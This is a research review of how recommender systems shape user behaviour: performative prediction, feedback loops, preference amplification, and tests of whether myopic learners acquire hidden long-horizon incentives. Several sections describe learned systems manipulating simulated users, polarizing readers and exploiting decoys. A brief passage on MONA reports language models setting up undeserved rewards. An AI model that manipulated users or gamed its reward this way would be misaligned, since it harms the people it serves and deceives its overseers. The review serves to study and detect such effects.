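Hardt examines what happens when predictions influence behavior more than Perdomo and colleagues' theorem allows. In Hardt's model, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on a *stable signal*, such as the video's quality, and partly on the platform's prediction. Suppose people would watch a video for 3 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of watch time. Starting from a prediction of 0, repeated retraining gives predictions of 3, 7.5 and 14.25 minutes, and they keep growing. The formula does not account for the limited time viewers have.

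Hardt proves that penalizing large predictions enough, a standard technique called regularization, makes retraining converge however strong the influence is. With a penalty that halves each new prediction, the video settles at 6 minutes. If influence is equally strong for every video, the final predictions are proportional to the stable signal, so the ranking reflects quality.

The ranking can go wrong if influence varies between videos, which Hardt's equations allow. Suppose video A would get 3 minutes of watch time unpromoted and gains 0.5 minutes per predicted minute, while video B would get 2 and gains 0.75. Without a penalty, A settles at 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6 minutes and B at 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8. B ranks higher because promotion adds more to its watch time. An outsider might conclude that the system had learned to favor content that influences people, although every training run only fitted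 past watch times.

Hardt also shows how to measure the influence. In the click example, the prediction rises by 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075. Each rise is half the one before, so the strength of the influence is 0.5. Three successive models are enough to calculate this ratio. The method assumes that nothing else changes between rounds, which is unlikely on a platform where the news and the supply of videos change daily.

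### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish two ways for a company to lower its prediction loss. *Learning* means fitting the population as it is. *Steering* means moving the population towards behavior that gives a lower loss. The loss after deploying a new model is the sum of two parts:

loss on current data + change in loss caused by people's response to the new model

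In the click example, moving from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.40 + (0.20 − 0.40) = 0.20. Retraining doesn't make this move because it minimizes only the loss on current data. To steer users, a company must take their response into account. It could build an explicit model of how people react, or use randomized experiments and A/B tests to choose between models. A company could therefore steer users even if its click predictor only learns. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform might reward creators for consistency, which makes their audiences more predictable, or recommend addictive content to viewers.

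Hardt and colleagues define a company's *performative power* as the largest average change in users' data that it could cause by changing its algorithm. They prove that the company's gain from steering users is at most a fixed multiple of this power. So if users barely react to the algorithm, ordinary supervised learning is close to the best the company can do. In their market model, personalization increases performative power and competition reduces it. In one case, two competing firms are enough to reduce it to zero.

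Hardt and colleagues propose finding a lower limit on a recommender's power by measuring how consumption changes when the top two items swap places. Such a swap can change what people watch even if their preferences stay the same.

### Retraining on biased records

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, isolated the biased-log effect by simulating users whose tastes never change. Each community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Users chose one item at a time, based on its appeal and its position in the list. An item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of the top item to be chosen over it. When a user picks an item largely because it is at the top, the next model treats the choice as a sign of taste. Chaney and colleagues call this *algorithmic confounding*.

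They tested four common kinds of recommender, along with random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true tastes. When they trained the recommenders only once, similar users at first consumed more of the same items than they would have under ideal recommendations, but this excess then disappeared. When they retrained at every step, the excess kept growing for every system except the random one, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose behavior had converged most with that of similar users. In a preliminary test, reweighting the records to correct for the bias reduced the convergence and increased the value users got.

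So behavior can become more uniform while tastes stay fixed. Later simulations give different results on whether each person's own choices narrow. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which uses Amazon data, finds that the feedback loop makes each individual's purchases more varied but reduces variety across customers. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which uses retail and music data, finds that when how much people rely on recommendations is held fixed, individual variety falls over time with every recommender tested.

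### When exposure feeds interest

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that users' interests change. Its model has one user, who has a separate level of interest in each item. In the reinforcing case, interest rises a little when the user clicks on an item and falls a little when they see it and don't click. At interest level 0, the chance of a click is 50%, so interest is as likely to rise as to fall. At level 1 the chance is 73%, so interest usually rises further, and at level −1 it is 27%, so interest usually falls further.

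Jiang and colleagues call interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that interest in an item shown endlessly becomes degenerate if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. If each step is also limited in size, and the average drift away from the middle stays above a fixed minimum at the extremes, interest moves away permanently.

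They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing 5 items at a time from a pool of 100. Interests degenerated fastest when the recommender had information on which items would increase the user's interest most quickly and always showed those, a strategy that also maximized clicks in the long run. A myopic system with perfect information about the user's current interests was second, followed by two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB. Random recommendations also made interests degenerate, but much more slowly. All the systems except the random one soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items. In this model, interests degenerate even when the recommender doesn't plan ahead, but planning speeds this up.

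More exploration and a growing supply of new items slow the loop. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, interests stopped degenerating under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough for UCB and random choice. Under the two systems with perfect knowledge, interests kept degenerating at every growth rate tested. But exploration in the form of a little random noise made interests degenerate faster under the myopic system with perfect knowledge, because the system came across items that reinforced interest more strongly.

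These results depend on the assumption that exposure reinforces interest. Jiang and colleagues show that if interest instead tends to return to a normal level, it doesn't degenerate, no matter how often the item appears. They acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly, so studying this in practice would require a good proxy.

The results of opinion models similarly depend on their assumptions. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), personalized recommendations push simulated users to extreme opinions. Occasionally recommending content that differs from a user's view keeps opinions fluctuating around intermediate values, with some loss of engagement. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, find that many kinds of content do not change opinions at all, and that the risk of polarization depends on the initial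 distribution of opinions. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can also be designed to keep a user's preferences almost unchanged by recommending a suitable mix of items, provided that the initial preferences are known and the choice of items is rich enough.

### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their own model uses *matrix factorization*, which represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers and computes a score from the two lists. The higher the score, the more likely the user is to see the item and the higher the predicted chance that they will like it.

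The main assumption is that users are more likely to enjoy an item than the system predicts if the item's score is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For a user halfway along the paper's scale of sensitivity, when the system predicts a 62% chance of liking an item, the true chance is 79%. If the next model predicts 79%, the true chance becomes 85%, and the gap keeps narrowing this way without ever closing.

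Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough, this system has only one resting point, where it has no information about the user's tastes. Any slight preference grows from there. In simulations with artificial items and with real film and music ratings, the user's chance of liking an item moved towards 1 if the item's score was positive and towards 0 if it was negative.

The click example behaves differently because its users click less than predicted when the prediction is above 0.6. A prediction of 0.7, for instance, produces a click rate of 0.65, so retraining lowers the prediction. Whether retraining settles at a moderate level or goes to an extreme therefore depends on how real people respond to being shown more of something, which theory alone cannot determine.

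Removing most of the problematic content did not stop amplification in the simulations. Even when such items made up only 0.1% of the pool, a user drawn to them became steadily more likely to see them. The effect was weaker when the system updated its model of the user more slowly.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment at Facebook, where several of them worked. They selected people for whom more than a quarter of recommended videos over a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these people, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group and interacted up to 2% more with content overall, through actions such as likes and comments. This suggests that recommending so many of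 these videos was not maximizing engagement, which fits an unplanned loop better than a successful long-term strategy. But the experiment measured what people saw and did, so it cannot establish whether the recommender had changed their tastes.

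## Tests of whether short-sighted learners stay short-sighted

Engineers can give a recommender a short-sighted objective, but the finished system may still give up performance now for better performance later. Krueger and colleagues tested for this in two very simple environments, where a learner can do worse at one step to make the next step easier. They call these *unit tests*, a programmers' term for small checks on single pieces of code. A learner passes if it does not make this trade.

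### Two simple tests

The first test uses supervised learning. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, with no information about either. Both have a mean of 0, so predicting 0 for each gives the lowest expected squared error. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, instead of having variance σ².

Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 (0.5²) to the expected squared error at each step. It also removes σ² from the error on the first number one step later, so it lowers the total error if σ² is greater than 0.25. Ordinary training still pushes that prediction towards 0, because each adjustment reduces only the error on the current pair of numbers.

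The second test has a reinforcement learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
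| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating maximizes the discounted return when the discount factor γ is above 0.5, and Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0. The learner's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, which the standard REINFORCE method adjusted in response to each reward. A learner failed if it cooperated more often than it defected.

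With plain training, learners almost never took the opportunity in either test.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, the loop scored the learners on their performance at the last step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly varied settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same.

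With large populations, learners often failed both tests. In the game, which used populations of 10 to 1,000 learners, failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between copying. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to cooperate a lot, and frequent copying can spread them before ordinary training turns them back into defectors.

Population-based training copies both what learners have learned and their settings, which gives it more control than most automated tuning. Failures might therefore be rarer with a tuner that selects only settings.

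An outer loop that compares learners over many steps can favor behavior that is rewarded late in the interval. But cooperation also spread when T was 1, meaning the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate until one starts to defect. The table continues their example until all five are cooperating again. It leaves out ordinary training and breaks ties arbitrarily.

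| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
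| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | no change in behavior |

Defecting earns 0.5 only the first time. After that, each defector's previous defection lowers its score, and the outer loop replaces the defector with a cooperator. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so its latest reward tends to be higher. Selecting on that reward alone is enough to favor cooperation.

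To test whether a longer time scale could also cause failures, Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment that replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop. This outer loop maximized the sum of rewards over the last T steps, and learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1. An outer loop can therefore reveal the incentive either by measuring results over a longer period or through the correlation between a learner's present and past actions.

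Later outcomes can also enter training through the reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the models to use the first step to set up an undeserved reward at the second. Training each step only on its own reward prevented this. But in one task the behavior came back when the reward for the first step depended on how a fixed model completed the second. So limiting the horizon to one step prevents the behavior only if the reward for that step contains no information about later results.

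### Correlation without an outer loop

The correlation can cause failures even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0, that estimate is the average reward the action has earned. The learner chose an action at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the one with the higher estimate.

Suppose that in the learner's records, the previous action matches the present one with probability q. From the reward table, the two estimates are

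cooperating: q · 0 + (1 − q) · (−1) = q − 1

defecting: q · (−0.5) + (1 − q) · 0.5 = 0.5 − q

If the previous action is equally likely to have been cooperating or defecting (q = 0.5), the estimate is −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the learner defects. At q = 0.9, the estimates are −0.1 and −0.4, so the learner cooperates. Cooperating has the higher estimate whenever q is above 0.75, even though defecting always earns more at the current step.

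The correlation requires the learner's behavior to have changed over time. If a learner has cooperated at random 95% of the time throughout, its previous action was cooperation 95% of the time regardless of what it does now, and defecting still looks better. But if half of its records come from a period when it cooperated 95% of the time and half from a period when it defected 95% of the time, q is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905.

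In 3 of the first 5 runs the paper presents, the learner kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated, and the behavior persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. But this happened only after Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and set its initial previous action to cooperation. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a myopic learner can keep cooperating, but not that it is likely to start.

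*Scheming AIs* (2023) cites the result to argue that training may optimize over a longer period than it appears to. The result is a weak precedent for larger systems because it depended on an artificial start.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) mathematically analyzes a related case, in which two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has two dollars and can invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but in simulations with large g, the learners mostly cooperated, in irregular cycles.

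While both learners cooperate, an occasional exploratory defection brings a high reward, which raises that learner's estimate of the value of defecting. Eventually one learner switches to defecting, and the other soon follows. Mutual defection brings low rewards, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change in the meantime because they rarely try it, so they soon return to cooperating.

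Banchio and Mantegazza proved, treating time as continuous, that when both learners start with the same estimates, cooperation can last only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). This limit is about 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8. Below it, the outcome depends on the initial estimates. The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so cooperation can last even if the learners give no weight to future rewards. It does not last if the learners update both estimates at the same speed, or if they also learn what the other action would have earned.

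### Bandits and the users they have shaped

A contextual bandit could make the same mistake if its logs come from users it has long been shaping. Suppose a video service can show either a short clip or an episode of a series. Users click the clip more often than the episode today, but those who saw an episode yesterday click more on everything.

| Shown yesterday | Click rate for the clip today | Click rate for the series today |
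|---|---|---|
| Clip | 10% | 5% |
| Series | 20% | 15% |

Suppose also that the bandit has no record of what each user saw yesterday, and that it has mostly shown some users clips and others the series. If 90% of the users who get each item today also got it yesterday, the logged click rate would be 0.9 · 15% + 0.1 · 5% = 14% for the series and 0.9 · 10% + 0.1 · 20% = 11% for the clip. The bandit would choose the series, although every user is more likely to click on the clip. It would be giving up clicks now for more clicks later, even with γ = 0 and no outer loop. If the service chose each day's item at random, the logged click rates would be 15% for the clip and 10% for the series, and the bandit would choose the clip.

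The error occurs only when the bandit lacks information about the user. A bandit that knew what each user saw yesterday could compare click rates within each row and choose the clip. Real recommenders use long histories of what each person has watched and clicked, which should reduce the error. But these histories don't record everything about a person's tastes and habits, so some error could remain.

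Acting on the error also tends to produce data that contradict it. If the bandit shows the series to everyone, nearly all users will have seen it the day before. The few who get the clip through exploration then click 20% of the time, compared with 15% for the series, so the clip has the higher click rate in the new logs. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for learners that estimate the value of each action when rewards depend on the learner's own policy. If exploration fades away and the estimates become accurate, such a learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. Always showing the series fails this condition, and so does always cooperating in the unit test.

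In some environments the learner never settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues mention recommenders as a real case where rewards depend on the learner's policy. For example, someone may skip a cat video they would like to watch because they expect the system to fill their feed with cats afterwards.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. A learner that evaluated whole policies would consistently fail the unit test, since always cooperating earns more than always defecting.

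### The toy news recommender

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also built the news simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed for their work on path-specific objectives. At each step the simulation draws a user, and more loyal types of user appear more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will choose, and the service picks the top article at random, weighted by those predictions. The user then chooses an article according to their interests.

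The simulation changes users in two ways. The loyalty of their type rises or falls in proportion to that type's interest in the top article. The type's interest in the article's topic also rises, always by a fixed amount, and the simulation then rescales the type's interests, which reduces the share of the other topics.

Every user chooses exactly one article, so no user can become predictable by never clicking. The network's accuracy improves if users' interests narrow or if one predictable type of user comes to make up the whole audience. This test matches Russell's wording about predictable users more closely than one based on the number of clicks would.

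Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the service and all starting with the same users. In one condition, the outer loop compared the learners' accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst. The other condition had no copying. They ran 20 trials of each condition, using matching random seeds.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. In a typical run, one type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

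Accuracy alone increases drift in this simulation, so it could explain some of the difference. Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners under the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was low. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors benefit from the incentive. But the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of the outer loop, because accuracy also rises when users become easier to predict.

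The pattern held in other settings as long as the audience started as a roughly even mix and its composition changed faster than users' interests did. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests change too abruptly, the outer loop can no longer select for the change.

This simulation shows that adding an outer loop can increase how much users change, even when each learner trains only to predict the current choice. It is not evidence that real recommendations change what people want, because it was built so that users change. Whether companies' own experiments act as a similar outer loop depends on how engineers choose between versions.

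### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the later benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. Under population-based training, that learner is a rival, because the outer loop ranks the learners against one another.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented every failure in the Q-learning experiment. There, the previous action in each environment now came from a different learner, so it no longer matched the learner's own.

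The method did not work in the news simulation. With the outer loop, it had no significant effect on how quickly or how far users changed, and without the loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner eventually returns to the copies it has already influenced, so context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. At first, users' interests drifted less with context swapping because the learners improved more slowly. Later, the variety of environments made the learners more accurate, and interests ended up drifting more than they did without swapping.

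## Simulated users: what long-horizon recommenders learn to do

A long-horizon objective can reward a recommender for changing what users want, but a standard algorithm might not learn how to do it. Testing this on real people would raise ethical problems, and their preferences can't be observed directly, so researchers have tested recommenders on simulated users, which are programs with known tastes and a rule for how those tastes change. The rule is an assumption about human psychology, and many of the findings follow from that assumption rather than from the learning algorithm.

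### Readers who react against opposing views

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that recommends 30 political posts to a reader, one at a time. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the reader's probability of clicking depends on the source. Training used five readers, ranging from "strong left" to "strong right". The strong left reader starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

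The simulation assumes a backfire effect. When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the resulting probability at 75%. Right-wing readers react the same way to left-wing posts, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the effect from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

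Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left reader 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing 7 right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the right-wing posts raise the probability of a click on each left-wing post from 40% to 75%. A myopic recommender that knew the reader's tastes would never show the right-wing posts, since each is a quarter as likely to get a click as a left-wing one.

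The learner used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 and earned one point per click. Its only information about a reader was how many posts from each source had been shown and clicked. With left-wing readers, it learned a policy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the reader's leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, although they got few clicks. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the reader was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it mostly gave centrists what they already liked. The same phases appeared with readers who had not been part of the training.

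Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. A recommender exploits it if it sometimes makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make, with the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The most direct test would be to train a second recommender on readers whose preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans rely instead on the pattern of recommendations. This evidence is fairly convincing, because showing right-wing posts to a reader already identified as left-wing has no other benefit in this simulation.

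Part of this result comes from the assumed psychology, because the backfire effect means that polarizing readers increases the recommender's reward. The algorithm's part was to learn which way each reader leaned and when to switch. But Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy for its environment. The deep Q-learning used at industrial scale has no such guarantee, and they left testing it to future work.

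They also tried a simple rule that picked the first ten posts at random and then kept to the source with the best click rate so far. It got about as many clicks as the learned policy. On average, about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing source, so this rule also polarizes readers a little by accident. Still, retraining the learner produced the polarizing policy every time. A simulator can provide as much training as a learner needs, with nothing else influencing the reader. On a real platform, noise could hide such a small advantage.

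### When a changed user is worth no more

The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* repeated the experiment with a different user model, in which each user has a political belief between −1 and 1. Content less than 1 away from the belief pulls the belief closer, and more distant content pushes it away. A deep Q-learning system earned a point for each click and lost one if the user left.

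Users clicked on 60% of this system's recommendations, compared with 61% for a hand-written rule that sampled different content for 25 steps and then repeated whatever had worked best. The learned system shifted beliefs only a little on average. A likely reason is that the chance of a click depends on how close the content is to the user's belief, not on what the belief is. A user who has moved to the far left is no more likely to click on content that matches their belief than one who has stayed in the center, so the system gains little by moving anyone.

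The same type of system could change simulated users' beliefs when the reward favored it. When the system earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, it learned, after longer training, to push users to both extremes, and they still clicked on 59% of recommendations. This suggests that the system trained on ordinary clicks left beliefs mostly unchanged because it had little or no incentive to change them, not because it was unable to.

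### The same users under two horizons

In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic and a long-horizon recommender on the same simulated users. They trained both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon better than comparing unrelated systems would.

A simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user engages more with items closer to that direction. At each step the user sees a list and picks an item, usually one that suits their taste. Their taste then shifts towards "convenient" tastes, which are those that the content they expect to see would satisfy, though they also give weight to what they like now. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

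They also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle, which lets a recommender get more engagement from those users. This builds in the link between predictability and engagement that Russell's argument depends on.

All users started with similar tastes. The long-horizon recommender moved those tastes strongly towards one region of the circle, and the myopic one moved them in the same direction, but less. The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The second row scores the same chosen items by users' initial tastes, and the third scores them by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The penalized versions had a modified objective.

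| Items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items its users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial tastes. The movable tastes and the two favorable points come from the assumed psychology, while the gap between the first two columns comes from the horizon. The myopic recommender's users also changed a good deal, even though its training did not reward later engagement.

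### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

On a real platform, nobody could directly observe the values in the last two rows of that table. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose to estimate them from ordinary logs before deploying a new recommender. A neural network takes the lists a user has seen and the items they chose, and produces a probability distribution over their current tastes. An assumed rule for how people choose turns these tastes into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the log. To forecast a new recommender's effect, engineers have the recommender produce a list, sample a choice from the network's prediction, add the choice to the history and repeat.

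The test used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network predicted tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule for how tastes change, and still did so when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong.

To judge which forecast changes are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts* as changes that designers have some reason to trust, and treat large departures from them as a warning sign. They consider two candidates, no change and the "natural" change under random recommendations, which roughly approximate having no recommender. They measure the distance between actual and safe tastes as the difference in engagement when each is used to score the same items. The distance from initial tastes is 3.72 for the myopic recommender (5.71 − 1.99) and 7.57 for the long-horizon one.

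Neither standard defines what is good for people, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. Random recommendations in their simulation also moved tastes, but in the opposite direction from the two trained recommenders.

The penalized versions maximized the sum of the three rows, with equal weights. This cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, leaving it below that of the unpenalized myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement as slightly lower, but a company might consider the loss large. The loss was only 14% (from 6.40 to 5.48) when they trained both versions on the learned user model and tested them on the original simulated users.

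The learned model could also overestimate how well the chosen items matched users' initial tastes. It estimated that the items chosen under the unpenalized long-horizon recommender would score 1.28 by those tastes, when the true figure was −0.08. But it correctly ranked the penalized version above the unpenalized one. A platform could therefore use such a model to compare candidate recommenders, but should be wary of its estimate of how much any one of them would change users.

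### Clicks on items people did not favor

A recommender can also gain clicks by exploiting how people choose, without changing what they like. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) built a test for this that applies to ordinary ranking algorithms. They show a simulated user each item alone and record the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities count as the user's favorites. They then let a recommender choose and order the items, and measure the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favorites.

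Their *manipulation score* compares a list with one sorted by the user's initial preferences:

score = exp( max(0, (F₀ − F) / (F₀ + F)) + max(0, (C − C₀) / (C₀ + C)) )

C is the list's click rate, F is the share of its clicks that go to favorites, and C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities for the sorted list. Suppose the sorted list gets clicks on 20% of items, with 80% of those clicks on favorites, and another order gets clicks on 22% of items, with 60% on favorites. The second order scores about 1.21. The lowest possible score is 1.

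The metric adds the two terms, so a list can score above 1 without getting extra clicks. A ranking algorithm that is simply bad at identifying favorites would therefore look manipulative. The click rate and the share of favorites are more informative separately.

In one experiment, simulated users choose between forms of transport that differ in speed and price. An option that is slower and more expensive than another can act as a decoy, making the better of the two look attractive by comparison. In one case, moving the decoy pair above the user's favorite raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% and cut the favorite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%. The simulation assumes the decoy effect, but the algorithms differed in how well they exploited it. After training on lists that used decoys, an algorithm that considers the whole list got more clicks than one that scores each item separately,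 and a smaller share of those clicks went to users' favorites.

A second experiment replaced the hand-written psychology with a click model trained on web search logs. Half of the training lists were in order of initial preference, and the other half were in the order that would get the most clicks.

| Ordering of search results | Click rate | Share of clicks on favorites |
|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 84% |
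| Click predictor scoring each item separately | 20.1% | 75% |
| Algorithm that considers the whole list | 20.3% | 73% |
| Order that maximizes clicks | 23.2% | 55% |

Even the ordinary click predictor got slightly more clicks than the preference order, but fewer of those clicks were on favorites. Ranking error could account for some of the drop in clicks on favorites. Each user also sees only one page, so the gain cannot come from changing anyone's later tastes. The logs contain pages of ten results, so the click model must extrapolate to estimate how people respond to an item on its own.

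### Click predictors trained on a planner's data

Zhu and colleagues also tested 20-step sessions in which users' interests can change. Each simulated user has a time budget, and high-quality items use it up more slowly. A planner with knowledge of the simulation steers users towards topics with better items, so they stay longer. It gets fewer clicks than the preference-based rule for the first nine steps and more after that.

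Two neural networks learned to predict the next click from a log that came half from the planner and half from the preference-based rule. Only one of them used earlier clicks from the same session. The last column measures how much a user's list of favorites has changed, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different).

| Recommender | Click rate | Share on favorites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
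| Follows initial preferences | 36.3% | 67% | 0.0024 |
| Click predictor without session history | 37.3% | 53% | 0.0074 |
| Click predictor with session history | 38.3% | 32% | 0.0140 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28% | 0.0203 |

The predictor with session history got results close to the planner's, although it was trained to predict the next click. Recent clicks may let it follow a user's interests as they shift, which then shifts them further. It may also have learned patterns from the planner's half of the log. In most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the strategy used to collect the training data strongly affected how manipulative the model trained on it was. An engineer who finds a click predictor behaving like a planner should therefore check which system produced its training data.

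By this measure, however, the planner counts as manipulative because it leads people to better items. The changes in taste were also tiny, partly because the recommendations affected only a few of the ten topics.

The last experiment used a user model trained on logs from NetEase, a games company. A reinforcement learner got a click rate of 55% and a measured preference shift of 0.77, compared with 44% and 0.65 for a recommender that followed users' initial preferences. Most of the measured shift therefore occurred even without an attempt to maximize clicks. Some of it may not be a change in taste, because the simulator adds each click to the user's history and then predicts the next one. In real logs, people who click on a strategy game tend to like strategy games already, so a simulated click on one raises the predictions for similar games whether or not playing it changes anyone's taste.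 The reinforcement learner's reward was the number of clicks on each list, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning across lists.

### How much the user model decides

In many simulators, users' tastes move towards whatever they see. Suppose interest in a topic runs from 0 to 1, and each item shown on that topic closes a tenth of the gap to full interest. A user starts with an interest of 0.8 in topic A and 0.2 in topic B. Engagement equals interest for A and 1.5 times interest for B, perhaps because the service has better content on B.

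A myopic recommender shows A because its first-step reward is 0.8, compared with 0.3 for B. After seven showings, B yields more reward per item than A would. Over 17 or more recommendations, always showing B yields more total reward than always showing A, so a good enough long-horizon learner will move the user to B. This result follows from assuming that exposure reliably changes tastes, that some tastes yield more reward than others, and that the session is long enough. The simulation tests only whether the algorithm can find the strategy with the highest total reward.

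The backfire effect in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation moves users' tastes away from what they see, but it gives the learner an equally reliable way to make users more valuable. They reply that they aimed to build an environment in which tampering could occur, not to model polarization in detail, and they concede that one can learn little from the simulation about how tampering would appear on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues likewise say they chose their set-up so that the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will have this property. Their main purpose was to test a detection method, so they needed a case with something to detect.

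These replies are reasonable, but they limit what we can conclude from the simulations. The simulations are good evidence that standard reinforcement learning can learn to act on an incentive to change users when the incentive exists and there is plenty of training, but they are almost no evidence that the incentive exists on real platforms.

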